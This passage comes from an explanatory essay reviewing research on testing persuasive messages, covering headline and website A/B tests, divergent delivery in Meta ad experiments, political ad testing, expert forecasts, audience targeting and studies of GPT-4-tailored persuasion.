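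*The Language That Drives Engagement*, by Banerjee and Urminsky, tested many textual cues that earlier research or industry advice had recommended. The cues did affect clicks overall, but not always in the direction that the research and advice had suggested. Another analysis of the archive, which Matias summarises, covered 24,333 pairs of headlines. It found that "I", "she" and "they" and their variants raised the click-through rate, while "we" and its variants lowered it. Chartbeat's data scientist tested a dozen styles and found that most had little predictive power, including short headlines, questions and famous names. Words such as "this" and "these" helped substantially, and length helped a little.

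A model trained on past tests can use all these patterns at once, along with others that nobody has named. Ye and colleagues trained several models on 12,376 headline tests and used them to predict the winners of tests that were not in the training data. They estimated that random guessing would be right 33% of the time. A simple regression on a numerical summary of each headline's text was right 46% of the time. Fine-tuned versions of Meta's small open model Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o got 47% and 49%. GPT-4 without fine-tuning got 38%, or 40% when given two examples.

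Current models would probably score higher, because the ones tested date from 2024 or earlier and far stronger ones have appeared since. A perfect score was also impossible, because some of the measured winners won by luck. Still, the models trained on thousands of tests from the same publisher and period picked the wrong headline about half the time.

People did worse. Ye and colleagues showed survey respondents pairs of headlines whose click-through rates differed significantly and asked which one was catchier. Over 4,571 responses, their accuracy was not significantly better than chance. The respondents were ordinary readers, not Upworthy's editors, who had already discarded most of the 25 candidates. Still, the result suggests that being human is not much help in predicting which of two competent headlines other people will click on.

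Ye and colleagues also simulated how many clicks each approach would produce. One policy used the first 20% of a story's traffic for an A/B test and then showed the winner to everyone else. Another skipped testing and showed everyone the headline the trained model predicted would do best. When a story had only 50 impressions per headline, the model policy drew 8.6% more clicks than the A/B policy. At 1,000 impressions per headline, the two drew about the same number of clicks, and a bandit beat both by nearly 3%. A bandit that started from the model's predictions did best, drawing about 5% to 9% more clicks than the A/B policy at every traffic level.

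The A/B test in this comparison had very little data. Even the largest simulation gave each headline only 200 impressions, or two or three clicks, whereas Upworthy's real tests usually gave each headline around 3,000 impressions. The simulation also treated each headline's measured click-through rate as its true rate, which makes headlines look more different than they are. The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that a rough prediction is useful when there is too little traffic for a proper test.

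### Tests of website changes

Companies that test changes to their websites find much smaller differences. Kohavi and colleagues have reviewed thousands of such tests, and write that changes typically produce gains of less than 1% and rarely more than 2% or 3%. They cite a review of 1,001 tests by the company Analytics Toolkit in which the median gain was 0.1% and the average was 2.1%. A few very large results, whether real or due to chance, must have pulled the average up.

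One likely reason for the contrast with headlines is that a headline is most of what a visitor knows about an article before clicking, while a button is a small part of an online shop. Another is that the largest websites can show each variant to a million users, so luck exaggerates the differences between variants much less.

Many website changes have no effect. Berman and Van den Bulte's *False Discovery in A/B Testing* examined 4,964 effects from 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform. It estimates that about 70% of the effects were truly zero. Among results significant at the 5% level, 18% to 25% were false discoveries, meaning that the variants did not really differ. At the looser 10% level, 28% to 37% were false discoveries.

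If 700 of 1,000 effects are zero, about 35 of those 700 will still look significant at the 5% level. For these 35 to make up 18% to 25% of all significant results, there must be about 140 to 195 such results, which means the tests detected between a third and about half of the 300 real effects. Even if the tests had detected all 300, about 10% of the significant results would be false, because zero effects are so common.

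The harm from sending a false winner comes mostly from ending the search for a better variant too early. Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), in *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, found that about 73% of experimenters stopped a test just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. Among tests stopped this way, the false discovery rate rose from 33% to 40%. Berman and colleagues estimate that an experimenter who stops looking for something better after a false win forgoes an expected gain of 1.95%, more than three-quarters of the gains in their data. Upworthy's editors, who watched their dashboard and stopped when satisfied, could have made the same mistake.

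### When each advertisement reaches different people

Advertisers can also run A/B tests on platforms such as Facebook, but the two ads in a test may be shown to different kinds of people, which researchers call divergent delivery. Meta, which owns Facebook, randomly assigns people to be eligible for one ad or the other. Its delivery algorithm then chooses which of those people see the ad. Each time someone could see an ad, Meta holds an automatic auction, in which an ad's chances depend on the advertiser's bid and on how likely Meta predicts the person is to click or buy. A difference in clicks can therefore reflect who saw each ad as well as the ad itself.

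When an algorithm shows two equally good ads to different audiences, one can look better than the other. Suppose that 2% of older people and 1% of younger people click on either ad. If the algorithm shows the first ad to an audience that is 70% older people, and the second to one that is 30% older people, their click-through rates will be 1.7% and 1.3%. The first ad will seem 31% better only because more of its audience is older.

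*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) measures how often ads in the same test reach different audiences, using 181,890 of Meta's A/B tests. Most of the team work for Meta, which gave them access to data that outsiders don't have. They compared the audiences of the ads in each test on 86 characteristics, including age, gender and the numerical profile that Meta uses to target advertising. In 22% of these comparisons, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful gap.

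Using the same settings for every ad in a test can reduce the imbalance. It disappeared when the ads shared the same objective, target audience, budget, bidding strategy and placement. But only three of the 181,890 tests met the strictest version of these conditions. A search over two years found 17 more, which were also balanced.

Google's advertising tests have the same weakness. The paper that claimed a 55% gain from rounded buttons also compared rounded and square advertisements on Google. Kohavi and colleagues point out that Google doesn't assign people to ads at random, and that the supposedly even split was 65,495 impressions to 83,331.

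Burtch and colleagues argue that divergent delivery is intentional and useful to advertisers, and for many advertisers they are right. A company that will keep running the winning ad on Facebook wants to know how the ad and the algorithm perform together. But the test misleads anyone who attributes the result to the wording alone, or who sends the winning ad to an email list. It also makes blind selection harder to compare with audience modelling, because an advertiser who tries ten ads and keeps the best may believe that no audience modelling was involved, when the platform was modelling the audience for each ad.

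A second limitation of platform A/B tests is that every group sees an ad. Suppose one ad raises its audience's purchase rate from 5% to 5.1%, while another raises a different audience's rate from 1% to 2%. The first ad wins the A/B test, although the second causes ten times as many purchases per person reached. Meta's separate Lift tests avoid this by withholding the ads from a random control group. In the 3,204 Lift tests that Burtch and colleagues checked, only 0.16% of the audience differences exceeded 0.2 standard deviations.

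Small choices in how clicks are counted also affect click-through rates. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a study of social media comments, used Facebook's A/B tool to test which of ten banners were most likely to attract clicks. The click-through rates, measured per person reached, ranged from 0.12% to 0.25%. In two later tests, each person saw a banner only once, and the rates were much lower. The twofold gap between the best and worst banner is not corrected for noise, and divergent delivery may account for part of it.

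### Whether clicks stand in for persuasion

The Upworthy archive can't show whether the most-clicked message also changes the most minds, since it contains no sales figures or information about individual readers. Ye and colleagues write that they can't even translate extra clicks into revenue because they have no data linking the two.

Estimating the correlation between a message's true effect on clicks and its true effect on beliefs would require testing many messages for both, each on enough people to separate real differences from noise. There is little evidence of this kind. The closest figures so far are the weak correlations between likes and donations in Caffier and colleagues' charity experiments, which describe single reactions to a few posts. There is therefore no good estimate of the correlation to use in the formula.

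How closely clicks track persuasion probably depends on what the click leads to. People who get a fundraising email usually have to click before donating, so clicks and donations should rise together fairly well unless the email attracts curious people who have no intention of giving. A click on a headline is further from persuasion, because it only brings people to the article. If a better headline brings 20% more readers and the article affects them as much as the others, the total effect also rises by 20%. The gain is smaller if the extra readers already agree with the article, or feel tricked and leave.

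Clicks also don't measure a headline's effect on people who read it without clicking. Of 1,000 people who see an average Upworthy headline, about 14 click. Changing the views of the other 986 by 0.1 pp would have about the same total effect as an article that changed the views of its 14 readers by 7 pp. Selecting for clicks may even reduce the headline's own effect, since a headline can attract clicks by withholding the point. In one of Robertson and colleagues' examples, the winning headline revealed only that the writer had known which one a girl would pick and had still felt crushed, which gave people who didn't click nothing that could change their minds. Its click-through rate was 1.10%, compared with 0.66% for a version that said her answer revealed something troubling about the world.

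Still, clicks are so cheap to record that they can be useful even as a poor proxy. Suppose that a message's effect on clicks has a correlation of 0.3 with its effect on beliefs. In the running example, the standard deviation is 0.5 pp for the true effects on belief and 30 points for people's answers. A perfectly precise click test would pick winners about as well as a survey of 360 people per variant. A persuader who can afford to survey several thousand people per variant would do much better to use the survey results and ignore the clicks.

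## What campaigns' own tests show about changing votes

Ballots are secret, so a campaign can't count the votes each ad wins. It can ask people how they intend to vote after showing them an ad, and such a survey costs little compared with running the ad publicly. *Causal Inference with Video Features as Treatments* (2026) reports that in the 2024 election cycle, American federal and gubernatorial campaigns spent more than $5 billion on television and radio, plus $1.3 billion on Meta's and Google's platforms.

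Campaigns usually keep their test results private. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses the archive of one testing company, Swayable. The archive covers 146 survey experiments from 2018 and 2020, in which 51 Democratic or left-leaning campaign organisations tested 617 video ads on about 500,000 respondents. Unlike the published success stories about website buttons, it includes the failures, because Swayable handed over every experiment on ads for or against a candidate and neither the campaigns nor the researchers could choose which to leave out.

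### How much the ads differ

Swayable randomly assigned each respondent to watch one of a campaign's ads or a placebo, such as a public service announcement about texting while driving. Respondents then rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for the candidate, and Hewitt and colleagues converted the answers to a 0–100 scale. An average effect of 1 percentage point could mean that one person in a hundred switched completely, or that many people became slightly more favourable.

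The table shows the results for vote choice. "Downballot" races are for offices below the presidency. The last column applies the best-of-n formula to the spread within a single experiment, because a campaign can choose only among its own ads.

| Election | Average effect of an ad, compared with a placebo (pp) | Spread τ across all ads (pp) | Spread τ within an experiment (pp) | Best of ten ads, compared with the average ad, if the test had no noise (pp) |
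|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.26 | 1.94 |
| 2020 downballot | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| 2020 presidential | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.51 |

The differences between ads' effects are tiny in absolute terms but large relative to the average effect. Hewitt and colleagues estimate the spread at about half the average effect, so an ad 50% better than average is not unusual. In the presidential race, a campaign that could identify the best of ten ads would get about 60% more persuasion from each viewing.

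These spreads estimate how much the true effects differ, but the measured effects differ much more. The presidential ads averaged about 717 viewers each, and judging by the published confidence interval, answers varied by roughly 20 points after adjusting for things like party and approval of Trump. Noise alone would then give the measured effects a spread of about 0.75 pp, and the true spread of 0.34 pp would raise it only to about 0.82 pp.

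Hewitt and colleagues separated real differences between ads from chance variation with a random-effects meta-analysis. This method uses the standard errors to estimate how much the results would vary if every ad had the same true effect, and attributes any additional variation to real differences. It also accounts for the placebo group shared by all the ads in an experiment, since an unusual placebo group makes them all look better or worse. As a check, the researchers simulated ads with identical effects. The method found significant differences in about 5% of the simulations, the expected false-positive rate.

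The additional variation is so small that measuring it takes hundreds of ads. Even with this archive, the 95% confidence interval for τ runs from 0.14 to 0.50 pp for the presidential ads and from 0 to 0.85 pp for the 2020 downballot ads. The interval for 2018 is 0.90 to 1.99 pp, but those data have more problems. For example, people who watched the placebo were more likely to skip questions or choose "no opinion". Hewitt and colleagues argue that this shifts the estimate for every ad in an experiment by about the same amount, which would distort the average effect more than the spread.

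A single test of presidential ads is a poor way to find the best one. The average experiment in the archive compared about four ads. If each ad had 717 viewers, the winner would appear 0.84 percentage points better than the average of the four, making it look about twice as persuasive as a typical ad. Its true lead would be only about 0.15 points, or 17% of the average effect.

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* seems to contradict the Swayable results. During the 2016 presidential campaign, they ran 59 experiments on 49 ads with 34,000 people. In most weeks they randomly assigned a new sample to watch one of two campaign ads, both of them, or a car insurance ad. The average effect on vote choice was 0.7 pp, which was not statistically significant but was close to Swayable's figure for 2020. The differences between ads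 were no larger than chance could explain (p = 0.07), and they concluded that ads do not differ greatly in effectiveness.

However, the 2016 experiments' best estimate of the true spread is 2 pp, about six times Swayable's figure of 0.34 pp for presidential ads. If it were correct, choosing the best of ten ads would add about 3 pp to an average effect of 0.7 pp, and testing would be very valuable. But the weekly samples of 1,000 or 2,000 people left only a few hundred in each group, too few to distinguish a spread of 2 pp from a much smaller one. Swayable's estimate is more precise, and the 2016 experiments could hardly have detected a spread that small.

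So the two sets of results are compatible. Coppock and colleagues were looking for ads with large effects, perhaps in particular states or among particular voters, and found none. That doesn't rule out differences that are small for each viewer but useful to a campaign with millions of viewers. They also point out that publishing only the significant results would have misled readers. For candidates' favourability, readers would have seen three ads that backfired and one that worked very well.

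### Whether rules can replace testing

A campaign wouldn't need to test its ads if it knew what makes one persuasive. Hewitt and colleagues collected many theories about this from academic research and campaign staff. Research assistants then rated the ads on features such as tone, emotion, production quality, use of facts and who delivers the message.

In 39 comparisons between elections, only one ad feature had a significant effect in the same direction each time. That feature was pushiness, or how aggressively viewers are told what to think. Pushier ads improved candidates' favourability more in both sets of 2020 races, but the same wasn't true of vote choice. Pushiness was also hard to measure, because two research assistants watching the same ad often disagreed about how pushy it was.

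Together, the main features explained between 0% and 32% of the variation in effects on vote choice, adjusted for the number of features. A rule that explains 32% of the variation has a correlation of about 0.57 with the true effects, so choosing ads by that rule would capture about 57% of the possible gain from selection. But Hewitt and colleagues fitted their rules to the results after the election. A campaign would have to know in advance which features would matter that year, and features that predicted success in 2018 did not predict it in 2020.

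One reason may be that how well a message works depends on what voters have just heard. An ad about a candidate's record may work well after an opponent attacks that record and do little at other times. The problem extends beyond politics. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* reviews persuasion research more broadly and finds that differences between forms of message are small and highly variable, even when researchers specify the conditions under which one form should do better.

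The features also cover only what theorists and campaign staff had thought of, and coders can miss what makes an ad good. An experienced professional might recognise a persuasive message without being able to explain it.

### How well experts pick winners

In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), Broockman, Kalla and colleagues tested that possibility with 172 short messages on 21 issues, including marijuana, student debt and border security. The messages came from sources such as advocacy groups' voter guides and politicians' social media accounts, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). The researchers showed messages to some of the 23,167 participants and none to the others, then compared the two groups' opinions.

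They then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 laypeople to predict how well the messages would work. Both groups did barely better than chance. Laypeople overestimated how persuasive messages are in general, but after the researchers corrected for this, the practitioners did not predict meaningfully better than laypeople. Neither long experience nor expertise in the issue helped.

Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reports that 65% of these practitioners had worked in politics for more than a decade and 91% had helped to develop messages. The sample was 72% Democrats and 11% Republicans.

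Some of the forecasters' errors may come from noise in the experiment, which collected 67,215 responses, or fewer than 400 per message even counting the control group. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and people's answers had one of 30 points, someone who knew every true effect would pick the measured winner of a pair only about 69% of the time. Professionals had also chosen to publish all 172 messages, so the set probably contained few obviously bad ones. Neither point explains why the experts did no better than the public.

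The practitioners also disagreed with one another, according to notes on an interview with Broockman in Stafford's *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*. Averaging many forecasts might reveal knowledge that is hard to see in a single one if the practitioners' errors are largely independent, but it would help little if they are mostly guessing.

Experts do somewhat better in other research. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages would affect mask-wearing among Republicans and Democrats. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, and the predictions correlated with the results, but all three groups expected larger effects than the messages had. Overestimating effects matters less for choosing a message than ranking the messages correctly, but it could lead a campaign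 to spend too much on messages in general.

Larger comparisons come from megastudies, single experiments that test many treatments at once on the same population. Milkman and colleagues tested 22 messages encouraging flu vaccination. Hewitt and colleagues report that every message had a positive effect, ranging from 1 to 3 percentage points. An early abstract of the study by Broockman and colleagues, reproduced in The Democratic Strategist's *Predicting Success of Political Messages Is a Challenge*, cites this megastudy as evidence of the surprising limits of expert forecasts.

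Asking members of the public which message they find most persuasive is another cheap but unreliable substitute for an experiment. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that perceived persuasiveness rarely correlates with actual persuasiveness. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* gives an example from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In preliminary tests, participants rated several messages as significantly more persuasive than a standard public health message. But in three studies that measured people's intentions to follow health guidelines, none of the four messages tested consistently did better than the standard one.

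Many professionals still rely on their own judgement. According to Grow Progress, a company that sells message testing, only 53% of the practitioners in the Broockman study said they often use rigorous testing to inform their messages. The company concludes that campaigns should test more. It would profit if they did, but the forecasting results support its conclusion.

The poor forecasts show that experts' general beliefs about the public help very little in choosing among finished messages, though those beliefs may still have helped in writing them.

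### What testing is worth to a campaign

Hewitt and colleagues simulated a typical US Senate campaign to estimate the value of testing ads. A campaign that doesn't test wins one net vote for every $200 it spends on airtime, an estimate from earlier research on television advertising. A campaign that tests pays $15,000 to produce each ad and $2.50 for each test subject, then spends the rest of its budget airing the ad that tested best. The true effects of the ads have a standard deviation equal to 51% of the average effect.

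For each budget, the researchers tried many combinations of ads and test subjects. They simulated 10,000 tests of each combination, including sampling error, and found the one that won the most votes.

With a $1 million budget, testing added 1,581 votes to the roughly 5,000 expected without it, an increase of 32%. With $5 million, it added 15,197 votes to about 25,000, or 61%. These gains are net of the cost of testing, which was roughly 10–13% of the budget at the best setting. When the spread in ads' effects was only 1% of the average effect, the best policy was to spend nothing on tests.

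The $5 million campaign gained almost ten times as many votes from testing as the $1 million campaign. It could afford to produce more ads, test them on more people, and then show the better ad more often. If it spent 12% of its budget on testing, the remaining airtime would win 22,000 votes with an average ad, so the ad it chose had to be about 83% better than average to win about 40,000. The $1 million campaign's chosen ad had to be 50% better than average.

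An improvement of 83% is plausible under these assumptions. The larger campaign's $600,000 testing budget could pay for 20 ads and 120,000 test subjects. If the tests had no noise, the best of 20 ads would be about 95% better than average.

The simulated tests are much larger than those in the archive, where a typical experiment had about four ads and a few hundred viewers for each. As calculated above, a presidential test of that size would improve on the average ad by only about 17%. But showing four existing ads to 717 people each costs only about $7,000 at $2.50 per person, plus the cost of a placebo group if the campaign wants one. For a campaign with $1 million of airtime, a 17% improvement would win around 850 more votes, while another $7,000 of airtime would win about 35. The first small test is a far better investment than the later, larger ones.

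The simulation probably overstates how much ads differ. The 51% figure is an average, and for vote choice in the 2020 races the spread was only about 40% of the average effect. At 40%, the $5 million campaign would gain at most about 11,000 votes from the same tests, instead of 15,000. Testing by the other side would offset some of the advantage, especially if the two campaigns had similar budgets.

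Four of the eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, the testing company that collected the data, and Hewitt worked there for part of 2020. The company's methods draw partly on its own patent. Its agreement with the academics let them publish whatever they found. The researchers registered their analysis plans in advance and had someone outside the team verify the results. These precautions protect the estimates of how ads differ better than they protect the simulation, which depends on assumptions the researchers chose.

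### Whether survey results carry over to elections

The $200 cost per vote already allows for ads being much less persuasive in real life than in a survey. The simulation's main assumption is that every ad loses the same proportion of its effect, so an ad that is 50% more persuasive than another in the survey also wins 50% more votes per viewing in the field. Hewitt and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested this, because a test would require measuring the effects of many different ads in the field.

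The assumption could fail if some effects last longer than others. Swayable asked about voting immediately after the ad, when a dramatic story and a dull fact might look equally persuasive. If viewers later forget the story but remember the fact, the campaign would do better with the fact, but the test could not have shown this. Paid respondents who watch a whole video may also react to different things from people half-listening to the television.

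Some indirect evidence supports the assumption. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed several studies that tested ads about policies twice, six months apart, and the ads that did better the first time also tended to do better the second. They also cite earlier reviews in which results from surveys and laboratories corresponded well with behaviour in the field. But some winning messages do not succeed again when retested, even in the same setting. In the COVID-19 research, one message that had raised people's intentions to follow guidelines had no significant effect in a nearly identical study about two weeks later. The first result may have been a false positive, or people's views may have changed.

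If ads' true effects in surveys had a correlation of only 0.5 with their true effects in the field, the chosen ad's lead over the average would be half as large. If both campaigns still spent 12% of their budgets on testing, the increase in votes would fall from 61% to about 24% for the larger campaign and from 32% to about 10% for the smaller one. Testing on this scale would increase votes only if the correlation were above about 0.16 for the larger campaign and 0.28 for the smaller one, so it can be worthwhile even if surveys predict effects in the field fairly poorly.

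The flu vaccine megastudy gives a rough idea of how much messages differ in their effects on real behaviour. If 22 normally distributed effects range from 1 to 3 pp, their standard deviation is about 0.5 pp, some of which must be noise. That is about a quarter of an average effect of 2 pp, or half the relative spread in the simulation. Vaccine reminders may vary less than political ads do, but a campaign still shouldn't assume that the differences it sees in surveys will be as large, relative to the average, in the field.

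Experts disagree widely about how much of the average effect survives outside a survey. Chen and colleagues showed people a three-minute video of a teacher who supported in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants. The video raised support by about 13 pp immediately and about 5 pp five weeks later. The researchers then asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how such results would carry over to YouTube ads that viewers can't skip. The median estimate was that 14% of the survey effect would remain, but estimates ranged from 1% to 60%.

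The low end of that range fits the cost of votes better. Practitioners told Chen and colleagues that 1,000 views of such an ad cost about $50 in the 2024 election. If a vote costs $200, each view wins 0.00025 votes, an effect of 0.025 percentage points. That is 1–3% of the average effects in Swayable's surveys. The calculation is rough because it combines a YouTube price with a cost per vote from television.

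Evidence from elections gives a similar figure. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) cites an analysis of presidential campaigns from 2004 to 2012, in which seeing 21 more Democratic than Republican ads raised the Democratic share of the vote by 0.3 pp, or about 0.014 pp per ad. Most of this effect came from changes in who voted, so the effect on which candidate people chose was even smaller.

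Effects this small are hard to detect in field experiments. Kalla and Broockman's 2018 meta-analysis found that partisan advertising and direct contact from campaigns had, on average, no detectable effect on vote choice in general elections. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) bought more than 1.1 million digital ad impressions and measured the Democratic vote share in the precincts where the ads ran. They found a small effect, estimated with reasonable precision.

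An even larger trial covered 1,999,282 registered voters in five battleground states during the 2020 presidential election. *Transporting causal effects from a randomized trial without "transportability"* (2024) reports that the trial's ads against Trump had no effect on turnout. Turnout doesn't measure vote choice, so the ads could still have changed some voters' minds.

By these estimates, ten million views of an average ad, at 0.025 pp per view, would win about 2,500 votes and cost about $500,000. If the relative differences between presidential ads carried over fully from surveys to votes, showing the best of ten ads instead would win about 1,500 more votes, and showing the winner of a test of four ads with 717 viewers each would win about 400 more than an average ad.

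## Experiments that fit the message to the person

An argument that persuades Democrats can leave Republicans unmoved, so showing everyone the same ad, even the best one, may persuade fewer people than tailoring the message would. The gain from tailoring depends on what the campaign would otherwise have sent. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) chose a demanding comparison, the single message that had performed best in a large pretest.

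### Targeting learned from test results

Their experiment had two phases (MIT News, *Study*). In the first, more than 23,000 people took part in mock campaigns about universal basic income and the US Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill. Some got only basic information about a policy, and the rest watched one of many video ads about it. A machine-learning model then used their answers to predict which ad would work best on people with a given combination of characteristics. In *Persuasive Political Targeting*, Druckman (2023) counts 26 messages and lists age, gender, party and moral values among the characteristics.

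In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned more than 5,000 new people to see no ad, a random ad, the ad that had done best overall, or the ad the model recommended for someone like them. Using new people removed the winner's curse, which would otherwise have inflated the apparent effects of both the best ad and the targeted ones.

According to Druckman, the targeted ads had about 70% more effect than the best single ad and 200% more than an arbitrary one. If the arbitrary ad's effect is 1, the best ad's was about 1.8 and the targeted ads' was 3, so selection added about 0.8 and targeting added another 1.2. Under the earlier formula for perfect personalisation, targeting could add that much only if ω were more than twice τ.

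The 70% is a rough figure. If the four groups were the same size, each had about 1,250 people across both policies. With a standard deviation of 30 points in the answers, the difference between two such groups has a standard error of about 1.2 pp before any statistical adjustment, which is large when each ad may move people by only a few points.

The advantage also varied between the two policies. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that targeted messages on immigration were more than twice as persuasive as the best single message, so the gain on basic income was presumably well below 70%. Perhaps arguments for the immigration bill that appealed to one party put off the other, while reactions to the basic income arguments differed less.

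Knowing several characteristics worked no better than knowing one, such as party. One likely reason is that the characteristics overlap, because someone's party partly predicts their ideology and moral values. Another is that there was too little data. Dividing 23,000 people among 26 messages gives each message fewer than 900 viewers. Splitting those viewers by party leaves about 440 on each side, but splitting them by four yes-or-no characteristics leaves about 55 in each of 16 groups. The standard error of a message's average score would then rise from 1.4 pp to 4 pp. A good model reduces this error by sharing information between similar groups, but it still can't learn much from 55 people. The extra characteristics didn't help with this amount of data, but they might help a platform with millions of users.

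In a second experiment, the campaign chose among professionally produced videos on several issues, so it could vary the topic as well as the argument. The targeted videos did slightly worse than the single best video but clearly better than videos that nobody had pretested, so the whole gain in that setting came from testing.

This kind of targeting doesn't need a theory of why people differ. Harukawa (2021) contrasts it with the psychometric approach, which starts from a theory of how personality types react to ads. Harukawa instead trained a model directly on people's preferences between candidates. This method and the contextual bandit that matched charities to people are both audience modelling, but in practice they amount to a separate selection for each group.

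A British experiment on climate policy compared the two approaches more directly. In *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025) assembled messages from interchangeable parts, such as an opening about jobs or energy security and pledges on transport, buildings and trade. Respondents repeatedly chose between two randomly assembled messages. The researchers then combined the most popular option in each category into one message for everybody, and trained a model to assemble a different message for each person.

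In a separate sample, support for net zero policies was 42% in the control group and 52% among people who saw the message designed for everyone. That message was clearly more persuasive than the individually assembled ones, which did better only among people who already favoured climate action. Individual targeting was more effective at lowering support, with messages the model predicted a person would dislike, than at raising it with messages the model predicted they would like.

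The model had little useful data, since each respondent made only four choices, and preferring one of two messages is different from changing your mind. But the message built for everybody came from the same choices. A few choices per person are much more informative when averaged over thousands of people than when used to make predictions about an individual.

### Messages that a language model tailors

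A language model can write a new message for each reader without a pretest. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tried this with GPT-4 and 8,587 Americans. Participants first reported ten attributes, including age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote them an argument of about 200 words on digital privacy, sanctions on China, NATO or renewable energy. Some arguments used between one and nine of the reader's real attributes, some used false ones, and some used none. GPT-4 was instructed not to mention the attributes, so that readers wouldn't notice the tailoring.

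Compared with a control group that read nothing, correctly tailored messages raised support by 4.83 percentage points (pp), falsely tailored ones by 3.12 pp and untailored ones by 6.20 pp. The difference between correct tailoring and no tailoring could easily be due to chance (p = 0.226). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 3.6 pp worse to 0.9 pp better with correct tailoring, so the experiment doesn't show that tailoring hurts, but a large gain from it is unlikely. Each extra attribute added 0.13 pp, which is also indistinguishable from zero.

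GPT-4 wrote the untailored text without personal data. Hackenburg and Margetts call this text the "best message", though no test had shown it to be the best. A persuader who had GPT-4 write ten untailored messages, tested them and used the best one would probably have had an even stronger baseline.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations for why tailoring did not clearly help. The same arguments may persuade most people. GPT-4 may have had a poor idea of what particular groups believe. Or its training may have pushed it towards the most common opinion within each group, so that it wrote for a stereotype. On digital privacy, messages moved people by 8.03 percentage points when written for the wrong kind of person and 8.02 when written for the right kind, which is consistent with any of the three. GPT-4 wrote the messages in July 2023, and far stronger models have appeared since.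 Hackenburg and Margetts expected that future models might tailor messages better.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on politics in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing position using a generic message, a message tailored to the person's background and views, or one of two kinds of six-turn conversation. These mostly shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 pp, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat a single generic message.

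The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 pp or more. If tailoring had increased persuasion by 70%, as it did in Tappin and colleagues' first experiment, the difference would have been roughly 1.8 to 2.8 pp, and the researchers should have detected it. They would probably have missed a 20% increase.

GPT-4 also made much the same case to everyone. When the researchers reduced each message to a one-sentence summary, the summaries of tailored and generic messages overlapped heavily, although the full texts differed. Argyle and colleagues treat this as a strength, because it separates the style of a message from its content. But the experiment therefore provides little evidence about how persuasive it is to find a different argument for each person. Even to write the generic messages, GPT-4 had to know which side the reader was on so that it could argue against it.

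### Experiments in which tailoring worked

The best-known evidence for personality targeting comes from Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), who ran Facebook ads for audiences with different personalities. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as substantial changes in behaviour when the appeal suited the audience's traits. Unlike most research on tailoring, the experiments measured what people did when they saw real ads. However, Facebook's algorithm decided which members of each audience saw which ad, so delivery was not random, and this could account for some of the apparent benefit of matching.

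In 2024 Matz and colleagues tried the same idea with ChatGPT. Meguellati and colleagues report that messages written to suit people's psychological profiles beat non-personalised ones across four studies. According to *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), the advantage was clearest for openness and extraversion.

In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) studied openness to experience, a personality trait that includes seeking new things. They took ten real political ads from Facebook and used a language model to score how strongly each would appeal to open people. British participants rated each ad's persuasiveness from 1 to 5 and completed a personality questionnaire. For each person and ad, the researchers calculated the gap between the person's openness score and the ad's, in standard deviations.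 Ratings fell by 0.07 points for each standard deviation of mismatch in the first study, with 440 people, and by 0.08 in a repeat with about 800.

They then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite ads in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. The effect of mismatch shrank to 0.01 with GPT-3, which was not quite statistically significant, and to 0.03 with ChatGPT. The experiment had no neutral version of the rewritten ads.

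*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three further studies in which people again gave higher ratings to ads that matched their openness. Some of the matched ads came with a pop-up warning that the text seemed tailored to the reader, but the warning had no meaningful effect on the ratings. The studies included only people in the top or bottom 30% for openness. This makes a match easier to define, but makes tailoring look more useful than it would be for people in the middle, whom neither kind of ad fits especially well.

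Meguellati and colleagues tested one-line ads for an imaginary phone on 400 people. GPT-3.5 or a human wrote each ad to appeal to people high in either openness or neuroticism, a tendency to feel anxious and upset. The openness ad by GPT-3.5 scored 0.43 to 0.60 points higher on five-point scales with people high in openness than with others. The neuroticism ads had no such advantage with people high in neuroticism.

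That comparison has a serious weakness because only the ads were randomly assigned, and personality can't be. Open people may like new phones more, whichever ad they see, and anxious people may like them less. The full results fit this explanation, since the matching group gave higher scores on all six measures for the openness ads and lower scores on all six for the neuroticism ads. Simchon and colleagues' analysis avoids the problem by adjusting for how open people rate ads in general.

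The best-known figure on personalisation by AI comes from Salvi and colleagues (2025), who had people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had demographic information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81.2% higher than with a human debater. The increase in probability is smaller. If a human debater succeeded in 30% of debates, GPT-4 with this information would succeed in about 44%.

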